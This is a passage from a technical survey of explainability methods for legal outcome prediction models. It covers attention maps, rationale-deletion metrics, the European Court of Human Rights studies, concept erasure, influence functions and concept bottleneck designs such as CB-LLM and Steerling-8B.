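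The LSTM probably explains much of this, because it carries information along the text, so the hidden state at "was" can already contain the reviewer's opinion. Suppose in the deposit case the hidden states at "deposit" and "45 days" each give "Yes" a logit of 2.2. With a linear output layer, every weighted average of the two also gives 2.2, so the answer is the same whichever phrase the map highlights. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with the gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65.

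Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked only whether attention weights show which hidden states matter to the prediction, regardless of how the model computed those states from the words. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and checked whether the decision changed. Their main results come from models whose last attention layer combines sentences, usually ten or fewer per text. Across four datasets, in 7.6% to 12.2% of texts, zeroing the highest sentence weight changed the decision but zeroing a random one did not. In 84.2% to 89.6% of texts, neither changed it.

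Serrano and Smith also removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the model's decision changed. This usually took fewer removals than a random order, so the weights were informative, but ordering by gradient often worked better. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix in context from the surrounding text, the gradient order needed fewer removals for more than half of the test texts. They conclude that attention is only a noisy predictor of importance.

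Wiegreffe and Pinter objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that Jain and Wallace had searched for new attention weights separately for each text, independently of the parameters that compute them. Such a search shows that alternative weights exist, but not that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that such adversarial weights perform less reliably than the learned ones.

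The type of task also matters. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) compares learned attention with attention that gives every word the same weight. In text classification the two performed about equally well, so the learned weights could explain little. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied Wiegreffe and Pinter's training method to question answering and sentence inference, but the method did not produce different attention patterns. Alternative patterns may therefore be common mainly in tasks where attention contributes little to performance.

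Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the same prediction. That seems too strong, because a model that put its weight on "waste" took its information from that position, regardless of what other weights would have produced. But the information at that position may have come from other words. Most readers of a heat map overestimate what it shows, because attention weights show only which positions an attention layer drew on.

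### What carries over to generative models

Jain and Wallace limited their warning to models with recurrent encoders such as LSTMs. Generative transformers mix context into their hidden states at every layer, so the final vector at "deposit" may contain the dates, the payments and a provisional answer. The main reason for distrusting attention maps therefore applies to these models too, probably more strongly.

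The experiments on code-writing models and legal neurons described earlier suggest that generative models depend heavily on attention, so the finding that attention hardly matters to the output doesn't carry over to them. But this dependence doesn't establish that an attention map identifies the important words.

The 2019 tests are also hard to repeat on a generative model because it has no single set of attention weights to shuffle or rank. Any result would apply only to the heads and layers tested. A more direct test would block all later tokens from attending to "45 days" in every layer and check whether the logit for "Yes" falls. Changing "45 days" to "19 days" in the text is simpler and requires no access to the model's internals.

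### Deleting the highlighted text

Pawar and colleagues' necessity and sufficiency factors, described above, count how often a prediction flips. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, measure changes in the model's confidence instead. Let $x$ be the full text, $\hat y$ the label the model predicts from it, $\mathcal R$ the rationale (the highlighted passages) and $x_{\setminus\mathcal R}$ the text without them. Sufficiency is high when the rationale alone preserves the model's confidence, and comprehensiveness is high when deleting the rationale reduces it:

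$$\text{Suff}(\mathcal R) = 1-\max\big(0,\ p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid \mathcal R)\big)$$

$$\text{Comp}(\mathcal R) = \max\big(0,\ p(\hat y\mid x)-p(\hat y\mid x_{\setminus\mathcal R})\big)$$

These raw values depend on how confident the model would be with no information at all. Both normalised versions correct for this by using $\text{Suff}(0)$, the sufficiency of a completely masked text:

$$\text{NormSuff}=\frac{\text{Suff}(\mathcal R)-\text{Suff}(0)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)},\qquad \text{NormComp}=\frac{\text{Comp}(\mathcal R)}{1-\text{Suff}(0)}$$

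Suppose a model predicts that the landlord must pay, with "45 days" and "paid all the rent" as the rationale. The model's confidence is 0.90 on the full text, 0.80 on the rationale alone, 0.70 on the text without the rationale and 0.50 on a blank text.

- Raw sufficiency is $1-(0.90-0.80)=0.90$, and raw comprehensiveness is $0.90-0.70=0.20$.
- The blank text has a sufficiency of $1-(0.90-0.50)=0.60$.
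- Normalised sufficiency is $(0.90-0.60)/(1-0.60)=0.75$.
- Normalised comprehensiveness is $0.20/(1-0.60)=0.50$.

The whole text raises the model's confidence by 0.40 compared with a blank page. The rationale alone produces three-quarters of that gain, and the text without the rationale produces half. These shares need not add up to 1, because the remaining text may repeat the same facts or work only in combination with the rationale.

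Normalisation can make a tiny effect look large. If confidence is 0.55 on the full text, 0.51 without the rationale and 0.50 on a blank text, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.80, although deleting the rationale lowered confidence by only 0.04. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition also matters here, because a model trained on whole judgments is unfamiliar with pages of fragments.

### The Human Rights Court study

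Namazov and colleagues applied these measures to a model that reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and predicts whether the Court found a violation. They first had to correct the data. A dataset that Ilias Chalkidis and others published in 2019 labelled 5,263 cases "no violation", but only 1,143 of those labels were correct. Most of the other cases were inadmissible applications, which the Court had rejected without deciding whether anyone's rights had been violated. In some, the Court had found a violation but a keyword search had missed it. In a 2021 dataset from Chalkidis and others, 1,005 out of 1,045 labels were correct.

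Such errors affect explanations as well as accuracy. If most of the "no violation" cases are inadmissible, a model can do well by learning to recognize inadmissible applications, and a faithful explanation would highlight the words it used to recognize them.

The new dataset draws on about 390,000 records from the Court's database, up to December 2025. After filtering, it contains 15,221 cases with a violation and 1,573 without. Namazov and colleagues trained LEGAL-BERT, an encoder pre-trained on legal text, on a subset with 1,573 cases of each kind, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77.

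They used two post-hoc methods to extract rationales. The first, MaRC, gives every token a mask value $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1 and blends the token $x_i$ with an uninformative one, $b_i$:

$$\tilde x_i=\lambda_i x_i+(1-\lambda_i)b_i$$

The first method adjusts the mask until the model gives the same label as before from the unmasked part but not from the rest, with extra terms that favour short, connected passages. The second method, ISR, scores the tokens in seven ways, including by attention weight and at random. It builds candidate rationales from those scores and keeps the one that changes the prediction most when masked.

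The table compares the two methods with random selection and with attention alone. The F1 columns measure whether the model still predicts the right outcome. Because the data is balanced, an F1 of 0.50 is roughly chance.

| Rationale from | NormSuff | NormComp | F1, rationale alone | F1, rationale removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
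| Attention times gradient | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

The random baseline, the control that Pawar and colleagues' experiment lacked, scores surprisingly well. Masking randomly chosen passages gives a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.45 and lowers the F1 score from 0.77 to 0.54. Much of the apparent effect of masking any rationale may therefore come from damaging the text.

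MaRC's lead is hard to interpret because MaRC chooses its mask to satisfy the same two criteria that the metrics measure. Its scores show that it can find fragments that keep the model's confidence high, but not that the model relies on those fragments when it processes the whole case. The metrics also partly measure what ISR selects for, which may be why ISR does well on comprehensiveness but barely beats random selection on sufficiency.

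Attention does no better than random selection on the normalised measures, but the model predicts the right outcome almost as often from the passages with the highest attention weights as from the full text (0.73 against 0.77). Namazov and colleagues also ran ROAR, a test that removes the highest-scoring tokens from all the data and retrains the classifier so that it adapts to the gaps. On this test, attention did best, and ISR did better than MaRC. The automatic tests thus rank different explanations as most faithful, and a developer could choose the test that favoured its product.

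Two legal experts then assessed ten cases, five on the right to a fair trial and five on respect for private and family life. Expert A read the facts, knowing that the Court had found a violation, and marked the passages that supported that finding. Expert B saw only the passages chosen by Expert A, MaRC or ISR, 30 sets in all, and judged whether each set supported a violation and whether it was enough to infer one. Expert B judged that ISR's passages met neither criterion in nine of the ten cases, and that MaRC's met neither in seven. Expert A's passages were far more sufficient, according to the paper, though it gives no count.

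Many of the extracted passages were unreadable. From *Malayevy v. Russia*, ISR extracted 25 fragments such as "agreement . 7 . on", which Expert B dismissed as random words. Expert A marked whole paragraphs or long stretches of text, averaging about 44 tokens, compared with 31 for MaRC. The experts therefore disagreed with the methods partly about format. They might have judged a method more favorably if it had extended each fragment to the full sentence, even with the same model.

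Namazov and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace Expert B, using three open models from 2024 or earlier (Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral and Gemma 2). The best agreement with Expert B, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for Llama on sufficiency, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71. On whether the passages supported a violation, no model scored above 0.29, and Gemma scored −0.23 when given no examples. The estimates are very uncertain because there were only 30 sets of passages, and we can't infer from them how the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

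### A bad explanation or a bad reason

Namazov and colleagues conclude that models often predict violations on grounds the legal expert finds unsatisfactory. Expert B's verdicts fit this conclusion, but the model may instead have had better grounds that the extraction methods failed to show.

Suppose a map of the deposit case highlights "deposit" but not "45 days", and a lawyer objects. The objection doesn't show whether the model or the map is at fault, but changing 45 days to 19 does. If the verdict stays the same, the model doesn't use the deadline, so the map is right and the model needs improving. If the verdict flips, the model does use the deadline, so the map is wrong and needs improving.

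A study can separate the two readings only with independent evidence that the explanation is faithful. In the Human Rights Court study that evidence is mixed, because MaRC does well on the normalised measures but not under ROAR. The verdicts clearly show that these highlights are of little use to a lawyer, but they are weaker evidence that the model lacks legal grounds.

*Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction* (Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh, 2024) faces the same difficulty. Its model, also based on LEGAL-BERT, classifies each article of the Convention as claimed and violated, claimed but not violated, or not claimed. The model performs well on unclaimed articles (F1 of 96%) but poorly on failed claims (F1 of 17%), identifying only 87 of 842.

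They used two methods to score each paragraph's importance to the prediction. Integrated gradients starts from an uninformative input $x'$, moves gradually to the real input $x$, and adds up the gradients of the output $F$ along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

The second method, contrastive explanation, looks for the paragraphs that separate the predicted class from an alternative, such as "not violated" rather than "violated". Staliūnaitė and colleagues compared both sets of scores with the paragraphs the Court referred to in its decision. The correlations ranged in size from 0.003 to 0.094 across classes and methods, where 1 would be complete agreement, and random scores sometimes correlated about as strongly.

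In one case about a father's access to his daughter, the model correctly predicted that his fair-trial claim would fail. Integrated gradients gave the highest score to a paragraph that reports, among other things, that the girl was pleased to see him, which if anything helps the father. The contrastive method's top-ranked passage was more sensible, as it reports that a court had refused his request because he had not submitted the required documents. But its second-ranked passage reports the mother's refusal to cooperate, which favours the father.

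The low correlations could mean that the model reasons badly, that the scores don't reflect how it reasons, or that the comparison is too crude. The researchers found the Court's references by automatic text matching, and a judge may cite a paragraph only to recount the history of the case. Attribution scores also depend on how a model splits text into tokens. Belew (2025), in *Attribution analysis of legal language as used by LLM*, applied integrated gradients to four BERT-type models processing US judgments and found that tokenisation accounted for most of the differences between them.

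### Erasing legal concepts

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't rely on attribution scores. They removed information about a legal concept from the model's last hidden state and checked whether its predictions got worse. If the concept lies along a single direction $u$ of length 1, erasing it means subtracting the part of the hidden state $h$ that points that way:

$$h'=h-(u^{\top}h)\,u$$

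Take the hidden state $h=(1,2)$ from the first deposit calculation, and suppose that its first entry represents "30 days have passed". Then $u=(1,0)$ and $h'=(0,2)$. With the same output weights as before, the logit for "Yes" falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and the logit for "No" from 0.5 to −0.4. The model still answers "Yes" without the concept, with slightly more confidence. In a real model the direction is unknown, so the erasure method searches for it by setting two components against each other, one to detect the concept and the other to hide it.

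The experiment covered 27 concepts that legal annotators had marked in the Court's decisions, including access to court, equality of arms and the presumption of innocence. Erasing them had no statistically significant effect on outcome prediction, and in some cases performance improved slightly. The largest drop was 0.26, from an F1 of 0.39 to 0.13 on failed claims in one of the two collections of cases. That figure probably overstates the effect, because the results table has only one baseline, which seems to belong to the other collection. In that collection, no test score fell by more than 0.16.

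Staliūnaitė and colleagues infer that outcome models are not reliably grounded in legal reasoning. The erasure experiment supports this inference better than the correlations do, because erasure changes the model's computation. But for many concepts, the classifier meant to detect them failed even before erasure, so the experiment may have removed very little. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of about 22 and 32 annotated cases, on which even a sizeable effect could fail to reach significance. Other parts of the hidden state may also carry much the same information in a different form.

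The experiment is most informative for concepts that the classifier could detect before erasure and that lawyers would consider decisive. If erasing such a concept doesn't change the outcome, a display that presents it as something the model relied on would be misleading.

### Relying on earlier cases

In *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models*, Valvoda and Cotterell (2024) argue that highlighting facts could never fully explain a legal decision, because lawyers justify decisions by relating the facts to earlier cases. They asked which training cases a model had relied on and whether judges would rely on the same ones. The obvious test is to delete one training case, retrain the model and see what changes, but that would mean thousands of training runs. They estimated the result with an influence function:

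$$\iota(z,z')=-\nabla\ell_{z'}(\theta^{*})^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell_{z}(\theta^{*})$$

Here $\ell_z$ is the model's loss (its error) on training case $z$, $\ell_{z'}$ is its loss on the new case, $\theta^{*}$ is the trained parameters, and $H$ describes how the overall training loss curves around them. The score estimates how the loss on the new case would change if the training case had slightly more weight in training. A negative score means the training case helps the model on the new case.

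Valvoda and Cotterell separate precedents that a judge applies, reaching the same outcome, from those that a judge distinguishes, reaching a different one. They define precedent narrowly, as only the cases that the judge cites, and broadly, as every earlier case in which the parties claimed the same articles. The strongest correlation between influence and precedent was 0.180, under the broad definition, for applied precedents where the Court had found a violation. The correlation never exceeded 0.020 for distinguished precedents, and its maximum for cited cases of any kind was 0.013.

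The last figure is better than it looks, because when at most 0.3% of the pairs are citations, even a model that ranked every cited case first could not reach a correlation much above 0.10. There were only 2,012 cited precedents of the most common type, compared with 643,377 on the broad definition. Valvoda and Cotterell report that a separate measure, based on retrieving precedents, shows the same general trends.

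The weak results for distinguished precedents are more informative. A lawyer distinguishes a case by finding the legally important difference between two similar sets of facts, and these models show little sign of doing so. Predicting outcomes better did not help much either. The model with the highest F1 score (0.68) had an overall correlation of 0.085, while one with an F1 score of 0.67 had a correlation of 0.157. As in the attribution studies, these results depend on the method of measurement, and influence functions only approximate the effect of retraining.

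### Selecting passages before predicting

One way to avoid arguing about highlights is to build a model that cannot read anything else. Chalkidis and others proposed a model of this kind for the European Court of Human Rights in 2021. It selects paragraphs from the facts and predicts from those alone. In simplified notation,

$$z=s(x),\qquad \hat y=f(z\odot x),\qquad z_i\in\{0,1\}$$

The selector $s$ reads the whole case and sets $z_i$ to 1 for each paragraph it keeps. The predictor $f$ receives only those paragraphs. During training, a penalty discourages the selector from keeping too many.

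In 2020, Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace, who came from both sides of the attention dispute, jointly published a method that uses attention weights to extract the rationale, as Namazov and colleagues describe.

In the deposit case, the selector might keep "The tenancy ended on 1 March", "It is now 15 April" and "The tenant has paid all the rent", and drop the paragraph with the parties' names. If the predictor reads only the original words of the selected paragraphs, it cannot use the tenant's name, which no attention map could guarantee. But if it receives hidden states from an encoder that has already read the whole case, those states may contain information about the name.

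Even with a strict separation, the selected text doesn't show how the predictor uses it. The predictor may compare the two dates with the 30-day limit, or it may favour any tenant who has paid the rent, and the same three sentences would appear on the screen either way. High sufficiency is little help here either, because the predictor never sees the rest of the case, so the selected text is sufficient by design.

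The selector is a further problem because it processes the whole text and nothing explains its choices. It could compute the verdict itself and encode it in its choice of paragraph, for instance by keeping the first when the tenant should win and the second when the landlord should. A predictor trained alongside it could learn this code and ignore the paragraphs' content. The tenant's name could then affect the verdict by affecting which paragraph the selector keeps.

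Chalkidis and others compared their model's selections with those marked by a legal expert in 50 cases and with those marked automatically in a larger set. Agreement with an expert shows that the selections are plausible and makes a secret code less likely. To find out how the predictor uses the paragraphs, someone would still have to keep the selection fixed, edit the paragraphs (for example, by moving the date back to 20 March), and see whether the verdict changes.

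## Models whose answer must pass through named legal concepts

A concept bottleneck restricts its predictor's input much more than a model that selects paragraphs before predicting. The predictor receives only a short list of numbers instead of text, each scoring a named concept such as "the tenant owes rent".

### From text to concepts to verdict

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, set out the general design for images, using knee X-rays and photographs of birds. An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores $\hat c$, and a predictor $f$ turns those scores into the answer $\hat y$:

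$$\hat c = g(x),\qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

In the deposit dispute, suppose the encoder reads the text and outputs 1 for "the tenancy has ended", 0.9 for "more than 30 days have passed" and 0.1 for "the tenant owes rent". A predictor with invented weights then computes

$$s = 2\cdot\text{ended} + 3\cdot\text{late} - 4\cdot\text{owes rent} - 4 = 2 + 2.7 - 0.4 - 4 = 0.3$$

The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts this to a probability of about 0.57 that the landlord must pay. That is low for such an easy case, because two of the concept scores are uncertain. With the correct values of 1, 1 and 0, the score would be 1 and the probability 0.73.

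A lawyer can check these four numbers against the law for every possible case, which an attention map doesn't allow. If the tenant owes rent, the score can't rise above $2+3-4-4=-3$, so unpaid rent always defeats the claim. If the deadline hasn't passed, the score can't rise above −2.

Training requires examples in which someone has labelled both the answer and the concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them.

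- Independent training teaches $g$ to predict the labelled concepts and teaches $f$ to predict the answer from the labels themselves. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- Sequential training teaches $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the scores that $g$ produces, so $f$ can adapt to the encoder's mistakes.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise a combined loss:

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),y\big)+\lambda\sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x),c_j\big)$$

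The first term is the error in the answer, and the second is the error in the concept scores. A large $\lambda$ keeps these scores close to their labels, while a small one lets the encoder move them away from the labels to get the answer right.

| Training | X-ray grading error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
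| Standard model, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The X-ray column gives the root mean square error in predicting a grade from 0 to 3. Using ten clinical concepts did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, probably because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The bird models had 112 concepts for 200 species and lost accuracy, especially when $f$ and $g$ were trained separately.

### Changing a concept by hand

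If someone overwrites the score for "owes rent" with 1, the predictor's score falls by 3.6 to −3.3 and the probability falls to about 0.04. This shows that the verdict depends on this concept score. The drop equals the weight (4) times the change in the concept score (0.9), so the explanation correctly predicts the effect of the intervention, as Madsen and colleagues' agreement condition requires.

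Changing the score directly doesn't explain how the encoder arrived at 0.1. The encoder may have relied on the sentence "The tenant has paid all the rent", or it may have learned that tenants who write formal letters rarely have arrears. To find out, someone has to edit the text, for example by giving the tenant two months of arrears, and check whether the score rises. Koh and colleagues add that an intervention changes a value inside the model and doesn't show cause and effect in the world.

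They tested interventions by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones. On the X-rays, correcting only two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independently trained model had the lowest error when all ten were replaced, since its predictor had learned from true values. But in a joint model with $\lambda$ set to 0.01, supplying all the true values slightly increased the error, because the values in its concept layer no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

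When they replaced a small neural network in the role of $f$ with a linear formula, interventions helped less, and they couldn't explain why. This is awkward for law because the linear formula is the one a lawyer could check.

A bottleneck can also reduce a model's reliance on irrelevant cues. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own kind of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model then misidentified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint bottleneck model. They stress that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. A legal bottleneck might similarly prevent the court that heard a case from affecting the prediction, provided none of its concepts correlates with the court.

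### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named after, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a jointly trained encoder gives "late" a score of 0.9 when the landlord is a company and 0.7 when the landlord is a private person, with the same dates. A reader would take both scores as a yes. But with 0.7, the deposit score is $2+2.1-0.4-4=-0.3$, and the probability that the landlord must pay falls from 0.57 to 0.43, so the landlord's identity reverses the verdict through a score that should depend only on dates.

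Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would block this particular route, since both landlords would then get 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) links leakage to soft scores and describes an experiment in which a model must tell whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, using only the concepts "this is a 3" and "this is a 4". True yes-or-no values for these concepts determine the answer for two of the ten digits and leave the model to guess on the rest, so they support an accuracy of about 60% if all digits are equally common. Soft scores let a model do better, because a difference between 0.02 and 0.04 can carry information about the other eight digits.

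Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in the X-ray task. They trained models with one concept at a time and compared them with a predictor that received that concept's true value. That predictor had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, so their scores must have carried much more information than the concept itself. Independent models had errors close to the true-value predictor's and sometimes slightly lower, which suggests that soft scores leak a little information even when the encoder is trained without the answers.

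Predicting the grade from the true values of all ten concepts gave an error of 0.16, compared with 0.42 for the joint model. The concepts were therefore nearly sufficient for the grade, and most of the joint model's error came from recognising them in the image. A legal model may well have the same problem, since applying the 30-day rule is trivial once the dates are known.

Margeloiu and colleagues also computed which parts of a bird photograph influenced each concept. The prediction for "wing pattern" depended on the whole bird, and the prediction for "leg colour" didn't depend on the leg. Their attribution methods may be at fault, as they acknowledge. But all birds of one species share the same concept labels in this dataset, so an encoder can recognise the species and infer the leg colour from it. The attributes in Hu and colleagues' charge predictor have the same weakness, because each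 case got its attribute labels from its charge.

Leakage is hard to notice because it tends to improve accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". It suggests keeping only the concepts that should be irrelevant to the answer and checking whether the model still predicts the answer better than the true values of those concepts would allow.

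Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage using mutual information $I$, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Task leakage means that the score for a concept reveals more about the answer than the true concept does, and inter-concept leakage means that it reveals more about some other concept:

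$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),\qquad I(\hat C_i;C_j)>I(C_i;C_j)$$

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns these differences into two scores, averaged over concepts or pairs of concepts. A low score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, and one had almost no leakage (0.0017 for the task, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for the others) because it predicts from the image instead of its concepts. The scores therefore need to be paired with a test of whether changing the concepts changes the answer.

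### Routes around the bottleneck

In designs with a side channel $\psi(x)$, the predictor has the form $f(\hat c,\psi(x))$. If the side channel adds 4 to the deposit score, setting "owes rent" to 1 gives $-3.3+4=0.7$, and the model still favours the tenant with a probability of 0.67. The concept has its full effect on the score, but the verdict contradicts the rule and nothing the model shows explains why.

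Designers add side channels because their lists of concepts are incomplete. A list is complete if, once the true concepts are known, the rest of the input adds almost no information about the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that lists are rarely complete in practice and that a strict bottleneck with a missing concept will be inaccurate, as an animal classifier would be if it had to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales". Some leakage is then benign, provided that training also minimises the model's error when every concept is set to its true value. The model can then remain accurate and still respond properly to corrections.

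This is a good argument for leakage when accuracy is the main aim, but a weaker one in adjudication. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions if its list of concepts is incomplete. But when the list omits a factor, a strict model gives a wrong verdict on visible grounds, and the losing party can point to the omission, whereas a leaky model may reach the right verdict on grounds that nobody can see or contest.

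### From classifiers to text generators

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CB-LLM, which adds a concept layer to a pretrained language model. One version classifies text and another generates it.

For the classifier, ChatGPT proposes a set of concepts for each possible answer. A separate model turns each concept and each text into a vector, and the product of the two vectors becomes the concept's training score for that text. Scoring every pair with a language model instead would take about 267 million requests for the largest dataset (560,000 texts and 476 concepts).

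Sun and colleagues then correct these scores. They set a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept belongs to a different answer from the true one. The concept layer learns to match the corrected scores $S(x)$:

$$\max\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\text{Sim}\big(f_{\text{CBL}}(f_{\text{LM}}(x)),\,S(x)\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model, $f_{\text{CBL}}$ is the concept layer, and Sim measures the similarity of two vectors. Finally, they discard negative outputs from the concept layer, leaving $A^{+}(x)$, and train a linear predictor on the rest:

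$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} L_{\text{CE}}\big(WA^{+}(x)+b,\,y\big)+\lambda R(W)$$

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second, $R(W)$, pushes most weights to zero so that each answer depends on few concepts.

| Accuracy | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopaedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| After correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
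| Standard model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

The correction closes the gap to the standard model, but it also uses the answer to rewrite the concept labels. Suppose that "owes rent" belongs to the answer "landlord wins". In every training case that the tenant won, that concept's score becomes zero, even if the facts describe a month of arrears that the court excused. The concept layer would then partly learn to predict the verdict instead of identifying the facts. Sun and colleagues present the correction as an improvement in label quality. That may be true for film reviews, because a positive review seldom contains much negative language, but the losing party in a legal case usually has some facts on its side.

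Sun and colleagues asked human raters whether texts that strongly activate a concept fit its name, and which of two models gives better explanations. CB-LLM's average rating was 1.5 times that of earlier work. Sun and colleagues call this an evaluation of faithfulness, but the second task measures plausibility.

CB-LLM's text generator has a second, unnamed layer beside the concepts, because no list of concepts could determine every next word. Gao and colleagues describe adversarial training that is meant to remove information about the named concepts from that layer. Sun and colleagues report that the generator matches standard models and can detect harmful requests and steer its replies. In a legal answer, anything the chosen concepts don't cover would still pass through the unnamed layer. *Concept Layers* (2025) criticises CB-LLM for depending on another language model for its concepts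 and for needing a new concept set for each task.

### Steerling-8B

Guide Labs released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and called it the first inherently interpretable language model (*Steerling-8B*, 2026). Sun and colleagues had already described CB-LLM that way, so "first" is debatable, but Steerling does aim for a concept list that works across tasks. Madsen and colleagues extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and academic prose. They do not list legal text as a separate category.

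The concept module sits between the transformer and the output layer and accounts for 4% of the parameters. According to Guide Labs, it composes the final hidden state from three parts:

$$h=\sum_k a_k e_k+u+\varepsilon$$

The first part is the sum of the embeddings $e_k$ of the strongest named concepts, weighted by their scores $a_k$. The second part, $u$, contains unnamed features, and the third, $\varepsilon$, is a small correction. The logit is linear in $h$, so it splits exactly into contributions from the three parts.

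In the first deposit calculation, the hidden state $(1,2)$ gave "Yes" a logit of 2.0 and "No" a logit of 0.5. Suppose that the concept "30 days have passed" supplies $(0.5, 1.25)$ of that state and the unnamed part supplies the remaining $(0.5, 0.75)$. With the same output weights, the concept contributes 1.2 to the "Yes" logit and the unnamed part contributes 0.8. Removing the concept lowers "Yes" to 0.8 and "No" to 0.3, so the model still answers "Yes", but with a probability of 0.62 instead of 0.82. This exact breakdown shows that the unnamed part is enough to produce the verdict.

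*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) lists the steps of Steerling's computation. The model subtracts the concept information from the hidden state to obtain a residual, then adds the concept information back. If this happens exactly as listed, the parts always sum to the original hidden state, so until someone intervenes, the module separates the computation into parts without restricting it. How much the named concepts matter then depends on how much of the prediction comes from them after training. Madsen and colleagues report that this share grows with scale and that the named and unnamed parts become easier to separate.

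Outside tests give some idea of how Steerling's concepts behave in a specialised field. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) ran Steerling on 45 medical prompts and studied why examples that encouraged action made its answers more overconfident. The largest shifts were in generic concepts about procedure and reasoning, not in medical ones. That may correctly describe what changed, but a legal user would learn little about the law from seeing "step-by-step instructions" as the main ground for an answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) tried to correct language models' errors with methods that included Steerling's interface for overwriting concept scores. It concludes that these methods could not correct the errors, even though the models' internal representations were close to perfect.

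Other designs make a network's operations more readable without giving it a list of concepts. Gao and colleagues describe Backpack language models, which store several fixed "sense" vectors for every word and predict from a non-negatively weighted sum of them, $\sum_i\alpha_i v_i$. A reader could see how much the monetary sense of "deposit", rather than the geological one, contributed to an answer. B-cos models replace ordinary multiplications with an operation that shrinks the output unless the input points in nearly the same direction as the weights. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.5 and the exponent $B$ is 2, the usual factor of 0.5 becomes 0.25, so the remaining signal follows the weights more closely. These operations are easier to trace, but someone would still have to connect the word senses and directions to legal elements and exceptions.

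### Legal factors as concepts

Lists of legal concepts existed long before neural bottlenecks. HYPO, a system that Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed in the 1980s, compares trade secret cases along dimensions such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. Its successor, CATO, uses the 26 factors described earlier, each of which is either present or absent. It also groups factors under broader legal issues, so an argument can move from facts to factors to issues.

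Factors suit a bottleneck well because legal experts chose them and each pushes the outcome in a known direction. In HYPO and CATO, however, a person had to read each case and enter the factors. Hybrid systems by Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon use a learned model to ascribe factors to the facts and a hand-written legal knowledge model to determine the outcome. The knowledge model replaces the learned predictor $f$, so an expert can inspect the law it applies and update the model when the law changes.

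The accuracy of such a hybrid is limited by how well its learned model identifies the factors. If a verdict depends on three factors and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, with independent errors, all three will be right in only 73% of cases. In many of the rest, even a correct knowledge model will give a confident verdict based on the wrong facts. Labels for training the learned model can also be scarce, as they were in Staliūnaitė and colleagues' erasure experiment.

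### What the constraint costs

The closest measurement of this drawback in a legal setting comes from motor insurance. *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) trained models on accident descriptions from a global insurer to predict whether the insured driver was liable, not liable or partly liable. Their bottleneck has eight concepts, four for each driver, such as "took defensive action". Two companies labelled these concepts in 2,000 statements. They chose the same concept and exactly the same words only 2.65% of the time. Agreement rose to 61.2% when a match also counted if one company's passage contained the other's.

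The model averages the labelled examples of a concept into a prototype $p$ and compares it with the vector $z$ of each sentence in a new statement:

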